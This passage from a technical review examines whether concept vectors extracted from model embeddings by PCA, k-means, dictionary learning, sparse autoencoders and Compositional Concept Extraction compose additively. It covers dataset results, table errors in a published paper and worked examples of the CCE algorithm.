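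Stein and colleagues describe the vectors from dictionary learning as highly accurate individually but argue that they fail to compose. However, a cosine of 0.745 is an angle of about 42 degrees, which isn't very accurate. Their conclusion that these methods don't yield compositional concepts on CLEVR still seems right, but probably because the methods found combinations of colours and shapes instead of individual ones. The results therefore don't show that good vectors for "red" and "sphere" fail to add.

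### PCA's missing concepts

PCA's errors on CLEVR have a different cause. It has only four useful components for six concepts, so it is expected to miss one colour and one shape. In the draft, its best cosines for the colours are 0.72 for "red", 0.83 for "green" and only 0.08 for "blue". For the shapes, they are 0.995 for "sphere", 0.71 for "cube" and 0.15 for "cylinder".

The shape values can be predicted from the cosines between the labelled means, which are −0.68 for sphere and cube, −0.64 for sphere and cylinder, and −0.13 for cube and cylinder. If one component points at "sphere", the perpendicular direction in the plane of the three shapes has a cosine of 0.73 with "cube" and −0.77 with "cylinder", so the cylinders are at the negative end of the cube component.

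This may also explain why PCA's results vary so much between measures. Its ROC-AUC is 0.97 for "blue" and 0.98 for "cylinder", which would make sense if the calculation counted reversed vectors. The linear model behind the precision figure can give a vector a negative weight, so reversed vectors lower that figure only slightly. The compositionality score allows only non-negative weights, so a reversed concept is effectively missing and part of the embedding goes unexplained. Treating each component's opposite as a separate concept vector could recover much of the loss, although the angles would still be wrong.

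Stein and colleagues repeated the CLEVR experiment with two other image models, a vision transformer and the older ResNet-50. On both, PCA had the highest precision of the four standard methods (0.90) and the lowest cosines (0.64 and 0.58). For the vision transformer, the draft gives cosines of 0.98 for "sphere", 0.92 for "cylinder" and 0.08 for "cube", so one shape is again missing. The colours fit the prediction less well, because their cosines are all between 0.52 and 0.69 and none is clearly absent.

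The factual statements cover three topics and are either true or false. These differences vary in three dimensions, so PCA should miss one of the four labelled concepts. It misses "animal", which has a published cosine of 0.14, compared with 0.37 for "true", 0.58 for "invention" and 0.69 for "company".

### Birds and statements

The other two datasets provide weaker evidence about the methods. On the bird photographs, the four standard methods have similar precision, from 0.629 to 0.663, and SemiNMF's precision varies by almost that much between runs. All four score well below the labelled means, but the dataset has only 261 photographs across nine combinations, an average of about 29 each.

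PCA has the best compositionality score of the four methods on the bird photographs but the worst cosine similarity. Its components follow the largest variation in the photographs, whatever causes it, so a component that mostly tracks the background can reduce the reconstruction error without representing a colour or a size. Cosine similarity is the more relevant measure here, although it assumes the labelled means are correct.

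On the statements, k-means and dictionary learning have better compositionality scores than the labelled means, but as explained earlier, this doesn't mean their vectors are better. The difference for k-means is only half its variation between runs, so it may be due to chance, but the difference for dictionary learning is five times its variation. Both methods still have lower precision than the labelled means.

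PCA's precision on the statements, 0.467, is about the same as for random vectors. The missing "animal" vector probably contributes but can't be the whole explanation, because PCA also lacks two vectors on CLEVR and does well there. The cosine of 0.37 for "true" suggests that PCA didn't isolate truth. Statements differ in many ways besides topic and truth, and PCA may not produce a component for truth unless truth accounts for a lot of the variation.

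### Mislabelled rows and columns

Some appendix tables in the published paper contain errors that change what the tables seem to show. Comparing the tables with the draft explains most of these errors.

The ROC-AUC table for CLEVR has two columns headed "ACE". For "sphere", the first gives 1.000 and the second 0.736. In the draft, the second column is headed "ace-svm". That heading probably refers to linear classifiers trained to separate the k-means clusters, since *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) later used such classifiers alongside ordinary k-means vectors. The k-means figures above come from the first column.

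The same mix-up is more misleading in the vision transformer table, whose single "ACE" column contains the "ace-svm" values. Those values are 0.610 for "sphere", 0.735 for "cube" and 0.695 for "cylinder", which makes it look as if k-means barely separated the shapes. The draft's column for ordinary k-means has 1.000 for all three.

The table for the birds seems to mix two measures. The rows for k-means, dictionary learning, SemiNMF and CCE average 0.724, 0.653, 0.117 and 0.750, which match the average cosines in the draft to within 0.001. The rows for the labelled means, PCA, Concept Transformer and random vectors don't match the cosines and look like genuine ROC-AUCs. If so, the comparison between random vectors and CCE is meaningless, even though the table lists higher scores for random vectors on five of the six concepts (0.933 against 0.834 for "white", for example).

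| Row in the birds table | Average of the row | Average cosine in the draft | Probable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.724 | 0.724 | Cosine |
| Dictionary learning | 0.653 | 0.653 | Cosine |
| SemiNMF | 0.117 | 0.116 | Cosine |
| CCE | 0.750 | 0.749 | Cosine |
| PCA | 0.893 | 0.503 | ROC-AUC |
| Concept Transformer | 0.844 | 0.061 | ROC-AUC |
| Random | 0.853 | 0.076 | ROC-AUC |

In the rows that do contain ROC-AUCs, random vectors average 0.85 on the birds, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing, presumably because the researchers picked the best of several vectors for each label in a small dataset. PCA's 0.89 is only 0.04 higher than this random baseline. For "large", PCA scores 0.677, which is lower than the 0.723 for random vectors.

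Among the misplaced cosines, "medium" has the lowest value in all four rows, from 0.07 for SemiNMF to 0.66 for CCE. Uselis and colleagues found that sizes in an image model can lie along a line, which puts the vector for a middle size near zero after centring. The same may be true of the bird sizes, in which case the low values for "medium" come from the embeddings rather than from any one method.

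For the statements, the rows for dictionary learning and SemiNMF seem to be swapped between the ROC-AUC table and the cosine table. Dictionary learning has a ROC-AUC of only 0.353 for "true", which is implausibly low for the best of several vectors. Its average in the cosine table is 0.89, well above the 0.686 in the main results. Swapping the rows makes both values plausible. With the rows swapped, dictionary learning separates the three topics with ROC-AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99 and true from false with 0.76. The labelled means reach 1.00 on all the topics and 0.91 on truth, so truth is harder to separate even with labels.

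These errors don't affect the main comparison directly, because its results are in separate tables. SemiNMF's cosine on the birds rose from 0.116 in the draft to 0.696 in the published main table, so the researchers evidently revised that result without updating the appendix.

### A later test of single concepts

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues tested several kinds of concept vector on larger datasets, including averages of labelled examples, linear classifiers, k-means vectors and vectors from sparse autoencoders. They measured how well the vectors detect and locate single concepts, but didn't test composition. Their results are still relevant to composition because adding concept scores works only if each score is reliable.

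Each token, a small patch of an image or a piece of text, gets its own score on a concept's vector. Many tokens that show a concept score no higher on its vector than tokens from inputs without it. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's tokens scored high on the vector for "person". On a dataset of labelled surfaces, even in the model's best layers, only about 40% of tokens showing a concept scored higher than 98% of tokens from images without it.

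The highest-scoring tokens were much more reliable. With classifier vectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the highest token score alone gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) Goldberg and colleagues report similar gains for other models and for most kinds of concept vector.

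However, using the highest score could make composition harder. If scores are dot products, averaging over tokens is linear, so the score for "white" plus "small" equals the sum of the two separate scores. This need not hold for the maximum, because the token that scores highest for "white" may be on a bird's wing and the one that scores highest for "small" somewhere else, with no single token scoring high on both.

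## Do sparse autoencoders find concepts that compose?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are now the usual tool for extracting concepts without labels, but Stein and colleagues didn't include one in their 2024 comparison. The closest method they tested was dictionary learning with a small dictionary, which seems to have found mostly conjunction vectors on CLEVR. An SAE's dictionary is usually far larger, so it has room for "red", "sphere" and "red sphere". Which of these it learns depends partly on how the training objective measures sparsity.

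### Why sparsity can favour conjunctions

Suppose "red" and "sphere" are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the embedding of a red sphere is their sum. An SAE that has both vectors can rebuild the embedding exactly with two coefficients of 1. The common L1 penalty adds up the coefficients, so it is 2. The embedding has length √2, so a single conjunction vector of length 1 that points at red spheres can also rebuild it exactly, with one coefficient of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41. A penalty that counts active vectors (those with non-zero coefficients) is also lower for the conjunction vector, at one instead of two.

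A dictionary needs many more vectors to cover every combination than to cover every part, and the gap grows quickly:

| Attributes | Concepts in each | Vectors for parts | Vectors for combinations | L1 cost, parts | L1 cost, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.24 |

With nine or more vectors, an SAE trained on the coloured shapes would do best to learn the nine combinations. With five attributes, it would rarely have enough vectors for every combination, and the dictionary with the lowest training loss would probably mix parts with the most common combinations.

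A conjunction vector lowers the penalty only on inputs that show the whole combination, so its benefit depends on how often the combination occurs. If 30% of images show a red sphere, adding a vector for it lowers the average penalty by 0.3 × 0.59, or about 0.18. If 1% do, the reduction is only about 0.006, and the vector would probably be more useful for a concept the SAE can't yet represent.

The two kinds of penalty differ when the parts vary in strength. If "red" has strength 3 and "sphere" has strength 1, using a separate vector for each gives an L1 penalty of 4. Using the conjunction vector for one unit of each, and "red" for the remaining two units, lowers the L1 penalty to 3.41. Both encodings use two active vectors, so a penalty on the number of active vectors is the same for each.

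*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data made of composed features. The results of such tests depend on how researchers build the data. For example, if two features almost always occur together, it is debatable whether the "true" concepts are the parts or the combination.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity can also cause splitting and absorption, which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) illustrates with examples from text. In splitting, separate vectors for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single vector for punctuation. In absorption, a general vector remains but misses some cases. For example, a vector for numbers stops being active on dates once the dictionary has a separate vector for dates.

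The penalty calculation above also explains absorption, which happens when one concept implies another. Every date contains numbers, so its embedding includes both the general "number" part and a part specific to dates. Using one vector for the sum of these parts incurs a smaller penalty than using two, and "number" then has a coefficient of zero on dates.

Absorption changes a concept's coefficient but doesn't necessarily change its concept score. If a dictionary contains "red", "sphere" and "red sphere", the sparsest solution for a red sphere gives "red" a coefficient of 0, but the concept score for "red" is still 0.71. The vectors for "red" and "sphere" compose in this case, and only the coefficients are misleading.

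Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce splitting, absorption and conjunctions, according to Martin-Linares and Ling, but don't eliminate them.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a larger SAE might be less compositional than a smaller one, because it has room for combinations such as "blue square".

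One study compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 vectors. The largest had less than half the reconstruction error of the smallest (1.14 against 2.72), although the average number of active vectors rose only from 35 to 44.

Leask and colleagues then compared each SAE's vectors with those of a smaller SAE, treating a vector as new if its cosine with every vector in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding a new vector to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. Adding any other vector without removing its counterparts tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 vectors in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new, so the smallest SAE had missed some information altogether.

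Some of the vectors that weren't new resembled several vectors in the smaller SAE, just as a vector for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". The threshold of 0.7 works for conjunctions of two parts, because an equal mixture of two orthogonal vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so the method could count some larger conjunctions as new.

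For a more direct test, the researchers trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 vectors of one GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE rebuilt each vector from about four entries in a smaller dictionary of 2,304. It broke the vector for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The parts for "Rugby" included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

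The parts explained 55% of the variance in the original vectors. Given descriptions of a vector's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of the vector from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough. The parts also resembled the vectors of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 vectors, which supports the view that large SAEs partly combine what small ones represent separately.

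However, 45% of the variance remains unexplained. Einstein isn't the only famous German scientist, so a vector for him must contain something more, just as CLIP's embedding of a red cube has a component specific to red cubes. The result shows that many SAE vectors overlap with simpler ones, but not that they are sums of them. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports that penalizing vectors that decompose in this way makes the dictionary's vectors harder to break into parts.

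### Combinations left out of training

A vector for "red sphere" doesn't help represent a red cube, so an SAE that relies on conjunctions should struggle with unfamiliar combinations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial embeddings whose true concept vectors they knew. Each embedding was a sum of a few concept vectors with random strengths, and there were more concepts than dimensions. They trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. In a simple version with three concepts, the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test data pairs the first with the third.

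An SAE can fail such a test because its dictionary contains the wrong vectors or because its encoder computes the wrong coefficients. To tell these causes apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an algorithm that solves for sparse coefficients from scratch for each input.

With the true dictionary, FISTA's coefficients allowed a classifier to detect a chosen concept in unfamiliar combinations with about 97% accuracy, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. The task is therefore solvable. (The paper is inconsistent about how closely the recovered coefficients matched the true ones, giving a minimum correlation of 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another.)

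Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary barely improved recovery. The dictionary's vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions, and better coefficients couldn't compensate. The dictionary is therefore the main weakness, but this result doesn't show that the encoder would work well with a good dictionary, and the paper concludes that SAEs fail at both dictionary learning and encoding. The result also doesn't establish that the wrong vectors were conjunctions, although conjunctions learned from the training pairs would fail in this way.

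Classical dictionary learning did better than SAEs on small problems. In a test with 100 concepts, its coefficients correlated at about 0.98 with the true ones with 1,000 training examples, while more data didn't close the gap for SAEs. With up to 500 concepts, it also beat a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings, with 92% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations against 83%. But its correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts, so it isn't a ready replacement for SAEs at the scale where researchers use them.

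The theory behind these experiments also suggests that concept scores could be unreliable even if every embedding were an exact sum of concept vectors. Apart from dividing by the embedding's length, a concept score is a linear rule. Suppose a model represents a million concepts, of which 100 are present at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover those 100 from about 920 dimensions, but linear rules need about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, between these two figures.

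Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied their methods to real language models, but couldn't test unfamiliar combinations of concepts because, they say, no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text.

### Adding an adjective to a noun

If SAE vectors represent separate concepts, describing a shovel as yellow should activate vectors for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this by comparing sets of active vectors, first on artificial data with 70 known features. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the set for two features together was close to the union of the sets for each feature alone, as expected.

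Bolik and colleagues tested real language models on sentences such as "This is a shovel", using 200 nouns and adding up to five adjectives to each. They recorded which vectors were active on the noun itself. Here, the result was different: adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the vectors that had been active on the noun without adjectives. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network, and the pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

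Absorption, in which a vector for "yellow shovel" could replace the one for "shovel", probably isn't the main cause of these losses, though it could explain some of them. Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, showed much the same losses. SAEs that always keep a fixed number of vectors active can't pass this test, because every new vector has to displace an old one.

The on-off comparison is also strict, because it counts a vector as lost even if it falls just below its activation threshold. On the noun, about 80% of the lost vectors that had been active in earlier layers were close to that threshold. A small change in the embedding could therefore switch off many vectors without changing the rebuilt embedding much. Some vectors may also track context, such as whether a noun directly follows "a", and should switch off when an adjective comes between the two. The experiment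 shows that the set of active vectors isn't a stable list of an object's properties, but it doesn't measure whether the vectors combine by addition.

In a separate test, Bolik and colleagues found little sign that these sets match human concepts better than the raw embeddings do. When they grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how much their active vectors overlapped, the groups fitted human categories slightly worse than groups based on plain cosine similarity. A word's overlap with its category word was also almost uncorrelated with how typical of the category people consider it, as when they see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

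### SAE vectors and human labels

Image datasets with detailed labels allow a more direct comparison with human concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 vectors, on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. One of their datasets was the full set of CUB bird photographs, labelled with 312 attributes such as the colour or pattern of a body part.

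For each label, the researchers looked for the single vector whose activity matched it best. They also looked for the best group of up to three vectors, counting the label as present if any vector in the group was active. The groups consistently matched the labels better than single vectors did, even after the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE to correct for there being more possible groups than single vectors.

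Conjunction vectors would produce this result. If a dictionary contains "red sphere", "red cube" and "red cylinder" but not "red", no single vector matches the label "red", but the group of three matches it perfectly. Klotz and colleagues instead give the example of a "striped belly" label split between a vector for stripes and a vector for bellies, but their method isn't suited to that case because it would also count plain bellies and striped wings.

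Even the groups of SAE vectors performed much worse than a linear classifier trained on labeled embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained more information about the attributes than the researchers could recover from a few SAE vectors.

A vector that matches the labels for an attribute may track something else that usually appears alongside that attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, for example turning a bird's solid breast pattern into a spotted one while keeping its pose and background. They checked whether the group for "spotted" switched on and the group for "solid" switched off. In a second dataset, they removed one kind of object from everyday scenes.

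On the bird images, TopK, a common type of SAE, matched the labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 vectors, but its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types responded less well at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

Finer conjunctions might explain the decline, though the paper doesn't test this. If a dictionary has a separate vector for every combination of three colours, three shapes and three sizes, "red" is spread over nine vectors. A group of three vectors would miss most red objects, so it would often fail to respond when an object turned red.

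### SAEs on images and captions

CLIP and similar models embed images and captions in one space, so ideally one vector would represent "red" in both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from each of four such models. With the same number of active vectors, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than semi-non-negative matrix factorisation did. But almost all of the SAEs' vectors were active only for images or only for captions.

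A vector that means "red, in an image" combines a colour with a type of input, so it is a kind of conjunction vector. It may compose with other image vectors, but adding it to a caption vector for "sphere" mixes two types of input. But Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many of these vectors were almost orthogonal to the directions that separate images from captions, so most of what they encode may still be shared by both.

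Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that standard SAEs miss concepts that images and captions share. They built artificial data in which some concepts had the same vector in images and captions. A standard SAE had a matching accuracy, which measures how well it recovers when each concept is present, of only 0.29. Adding a small training term that rewarded similar coefficients for an image and its caption raised this to 0.52. When the true vectors differed between images and captions, both versions scored about 0.82, so the extra term didn't seem to invent shared concepts.

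In six real models, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that vectors active for both images and text carried all of the signal that matches images with captions. Restricting vector arithmetic to the space of these shared vectors also improved image retrieval and kept the edited embeddings closer to real ones. Some of the separation that Papadimitriou and colleagues saw may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the models.

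SAE vectors also vary between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 vectors each on the same embeddings, starting from different random values. When they paired the vectors of two runs as well as possible, the average cosine similarity within pairs was only 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 vectors with the highest average coefficients, which accounted for about 99% of the sum of these averages.

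The main vectors are thus reproducible, but the average coefficient is a poor guide to which concepts matter. A concept that appears in one image in a thousand has a low average coefficient even if its coefficient is high whenever it appears. A person who wants to combine "white" with an unusual bird species may need one of the unstable vectors. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified over 120 interpretable concepts in CLIP's embeddings, but naming vectors one at a time doesn't show that they compose.

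### Do the effects on behaviour add?

An SAE rebuilds an internal state by adding vectors, but the rest of the network may respond to them nonlinearly. Removing two vectors together can therefore change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how often this happens.

For each prompt, they took the 16 SAE vectors with the largest coefficients at one layer. They removed random subsets of these vectors from the model's internal state, left the rest of that state unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They measured a single number, such as how much higher the model scored the correct form of a verb than the wrong one. They then predicted this number for each subset as a constant plus one fixed effect for each remaining vector.

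The additivity residual is the squared error of the best such prediction divided by the variance of the outcome. It is 0 if the effects add exactly. Here is a small example with two vectors, A and B:

| Vectors kept | Outcome | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 |

Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625. Dividing this by the variance of 1.1875 gives a residual of about 0.05. By this measure the effects are 95% additive, but keeping both vectors has an effect of 3, while the effects of keeping each one alone add up to 2. The residual can therefore be small even when the interaction is sizeable.

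Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The median residual ranged from about 0.015 to 0.08 across these 18 settings, so individual effects explained most of the variation.

This could have happened with any vectors if the later layers were nearly linear. As a control, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them, produced by rotation. The mixtures cover the same subspace and have the same sum. Removing random subsets of them also changes the internal state by the same squared distance on average, so a difference in the typical size of the changes can't explain the results. The SAE vectors had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, though by very different margins:

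| Model and behaviour | SAE vectors | Rotated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Mistral, gendered pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma, identifying an indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

The SAE vectors and the typical rotation nearly tie in the last two settings. On number comparison with Mistral, the SAE vectors do better on only 54% of prompts. Overall, the control is good evidence that SAE vectors are closer than arbitrary directions to the units whose effects add.

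The residual also depends on the rest of the network. For simple copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Residuals were lower in the later layer in eight of nine such comparisons, but the rotated vectors also improved in eight of nine, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer layers left to run. Removing only half of each contribution also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the network is roughly linear for small changes.

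Ma and colleagues then added an effect for each pair of vectors to the prediction. They judged it by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets they hadn't used for fitting. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.978 to 0.996, and it improved in all 18 settings. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms instead helped less, so much of the interaction seems to be between pairs.

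Steering was much harder to predict. The researchers added vectors instead of removing them, using 16 published steering vectors for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. Predictions from individual effects alone had a rank fidelity of only 0.587. Adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.779 and lowered the residual from 0.64 to 0.39, although some of the residual is error from fitting to a limited sample.

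Two features of the design probably contribute. A vector added at layer 12 changes the states that every later vector acts on, whereas the earlier experiments changed only one layer. Accuracy also changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong or back, so two changes that are each too small to flip an answer can flip it together. Adding up the individual effects therefore didn't reliably predict the combined effect, and this case is more relevant than the removals to anyone who wants to steer a model with several concepts at once.

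Choosing an SAE for its low reconstruction error doesn't seem to help. Across six SAEs trained at the same point in a smaller Gemma model, higher residuals were associated with more errors in predicting whether a removal would raise or lower the outcome, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Reconstruction error had little correlation with these prediction errors (−0.11 to −0.01).

### Additive effects without human concepts

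SAEs look better in the results on behaviour than in the comparisons with human labels, but the two kinds of result measure different things. The effects of vectors can add even if no vector represents a human attribute. Ma and colleagues prove that if the rest of the network is linear over the states they test, the residual is zero whichever vectors one uses. In such a network, nine vectors for the coloured shapes, one for each combination of colour and shape, would have perfectly additive effects even though none of them would represent "red" on its own.

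A less compositional dictionary can also get a better score. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an object is both red and a sphere and 0 otherwise, and an SAE has ideal vectors for "red" and "sphere". For a red sphere, the model outputs 1 if both vectors are kept and 0 if either is removed. The residual is one third, far higher than in any of the 18 settings, because the task depends on the combination. If the SAE instead had a single vector for "red sphere", removing it would account for the whole effect and the residual would be zero.

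The adjective experiment is compatible with additive effects for a similar reason. Ma and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and remove vectors that are already active, while Bolik and colleagues change the prompt and record which vectors become active. The vectors active for "yellow shovel" could have additive effects on the model's output even if they include only half of the vectors active for "shovel". SAE vectors can therefore help predict the effect of removing parts of a particular internal state, even if the representation of "shovel" changes from one description to the next.

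## How does Compositional Concept Extraction search for concepts, and does it work?

Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), which Stein and colleagues propose, looks for one whole attribute at a time, such as colour. It searches for a small subspace in which the embeddings form clear clusters, such as red, green and blue. A form of k-means finds these clusters, and CCE uses their centres as concept vectors. It then removes that subspace from the embeddings and searches the remainder for another attribute. The subspaces are orthogonal, like the components in PCA, but each can have several dimensions.

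### The algorithm

Each row of the matrix Z is an embedding with d entries. The user chooses the number of attributes M, the number of concepts per attribute K, and the dimension S of each subspace. CCE then runs M rounds and returns M × K concept vectors.

Each round starts with a d × S matrix P, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The product ZP gives the embeddings' coordinates inside the subspace. Two steps then alternate until the result settles:

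1. **LearnConcepts** runs spherical k-means on ZP. This version of k-means groups points by direction and ignores their lengths.
2. **LearnSubspace** keeps the clusters fixed and changes P slightly, by one step of gradient ascent, to make them more distinct.

The second step needs a measure of how distinct the clusters are, and CCE uses the silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

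s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and Sil(ZP, L) is the average over all points, where L stands for the cluster assignments. It is 1 if every cluster has shrunk to a single point, and negative if points tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.

Stein and colleagues found that maximising the silhouette alone led to overfitting. A centre that looks right inside the subspace may not match the centre of the same images in the full space. They therefore added a second term:

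maximise Sil(ZP, L) + Σₖ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ)

Here Cₖ is the centre of cluster k inside the subspace, CₖPᵀ is that centre mapped back to d dimensions, and Ĉₖ is the average of the cluster's full embeddings. If Cₖ is a plain average, the cosine equals the length of Ĉₖ's projection onto the subspace divided by the full length of Ĉₖ. This regulariser therefore favours subspaces that contain most of each Ĉₖ. It sums K cosines, each at most 1, so with 20 concepts per attribute it can reach 20, while the silhouette can't exceed 1. The printed formula has no coefficient to offset this difference.

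At the end of each round, CCE subtracts from every embedding the part that lies in the subspace, replacing Z with Z − ZPPᵀ.

### CCE on the four points

The earlier four-point example has two attributes with two concepts each, so M = 2 and K = 2, and one dimension per attribute is enough (S = 1). Suppose the first round starts with P pointing along (0.8, 0.6).

| Object | Embedding | Coordinate at the start | Coordinate at the end | Left after removal |
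|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| Red sphere | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Blue cube | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −2 | (0, 1) |
| Blue sphere | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | −2 | (0, −1) |

In one dimension there are only two directions, so spherical k-means splits the points by sign, putting the red objects in one cluster and the blue ones in the other. The red cube has a = 1.2 and b = 3.8, so its silhouette is 0.68. The red sphere has a = 1.2 and b = 2.6, so its silhouette is 0.54. The blue objects have the same two silhouettes, so the average is 0.61. The full centres are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.8 with its mapped-back centre. Adding these two cosines to the average silhouette gives an objective of 2.21.

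Turning P towards (1, 0) brings the two red objects together and raises both terms of the objective, which reaches its maximum of 3 at (1, 0). CCE stores (1, 0) for "red" and (−1, 0) for "blue", and removes the colour axis. The second round can then find only (0, 1) for "cube" and (0, −1) for "sphere". These four vectors are the ideal directions, which k-means could not find with any number of clusters. If P had started more than about 63 degrees from the colour axis, the signs would have separated cubes from spheres, and CCE would have found the same four vectors with the shape vectors first.

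The result depends on the settings. With M = 1, K = 4 and S = 2, the subspace is the whole plane and CCE returns the four combinations, as k-means does. If there are many nearly identical images of each object, both terms of the objective are then close to their maximum, so it doesn't favour attributes over combinations. The user has to rule out the combinations by choosing a small K and S.

### Is orthogonality guaranteed?

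Stein and colleagues say that CCE guarantees the orthogonality pattern by construction. DebugML attributes this to CCE projecting away each subspace before looking for the next. The projection makes the remaining embeddings orthogonal to the earlier subspaces, but the published pseudo-code doesn't restrict the next subspace P to the space that is left.

In the four-point example, every embedding lies on the vertical axis after the first round. A second subspace along (0, 1) gives a silhouette of 1, but so does one along (0.6, 0.8), because it shrinks all the distances by the same factor. Mapped back to the plane, the "cube" vector from (0.6, 0.8) leans towards "red". The regulariser gives different values for the two subspaces, since the cosine with the full centre is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. In practice it probably keeps the subspaces close to orthogonal, and projecting P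 onto the remaining space would make them exactly so. The pseudo-code also requires P's columns to be orthonormal only at the start of a round. If the gradient steps stretched them, subtracting ZPPᵀ would no longer remove the subspace cleanly.

Even exact orthogonality is useful only if the model's vectors for different attributes are orthogonal. If its vectors for "red" and "cube" have a cosine of 0.6, CCE must get at least one of them wrong. This is a minor problem on CLEVR, where the cosines between the labelled means for colours and shapes are all between −0.15 and 0.19.

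Mistakes in an early round also affect later rounds. If the first subspace on the four points ran along the diagonal from the blue sphere to the red cube, removing it would reduce both to (0, 0), and later rounds could not separate the cube from the sphere.

### Does a subspace have to match an attribute?

The clusters in a subspace are not guaranteed to be the values of an attribute that a person would recognise. Whether they are depends on the embeddings, and additivity matters more than orthogonality. The following argument is not in the paper.

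If the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes have independent random vectors, as in the theorem that motivates CCE, any division of them into three groups of three can score highly. With enough dimensions, there is always a plane in which each group collapses to one point and the three points are well separated, so the silhouette is 1. The regulariser is also near its maximum, because the groups' centres in the full space lie almost entirely in this plane. Only two of the 280 possible divisions are by colour and by shape, and CCE's objective would not favour those two over the others.

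If the embeddings are instead additive, a group made up of a red sphere, a green cube and a blue cylinder is centred on the dataset average, and so is every other group with one of each colour and one of each shape. No subspace can therefore separate these groups. Grouping by colour and grouping by shape are the only ways to divide the nine objects into threes so that some linear projection collapses each group to its own point.

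CCE would therefore fail on data that meets the theorem's assumptions, and its success on CLEVR is some evidence that CLIP's embeddings of those images are close to additive. This is better evidence than the perfect precision of the labelled means, which a random grid could also achieve.

### Results with known labels

The table compares CCE with the best of the other methods for each measure and with the labelled means.

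| Measure | Dataset | CCE | Best other method | Labelled means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to labelled means | CLEVR | 0.992 | 0.745 (dictionary learning) | 1 |
| | Birds | 0.770 | 0.719 (k-means) | 1 |
| | Statements | 0.804 | 0.686 (dictionary learning) | 1 |
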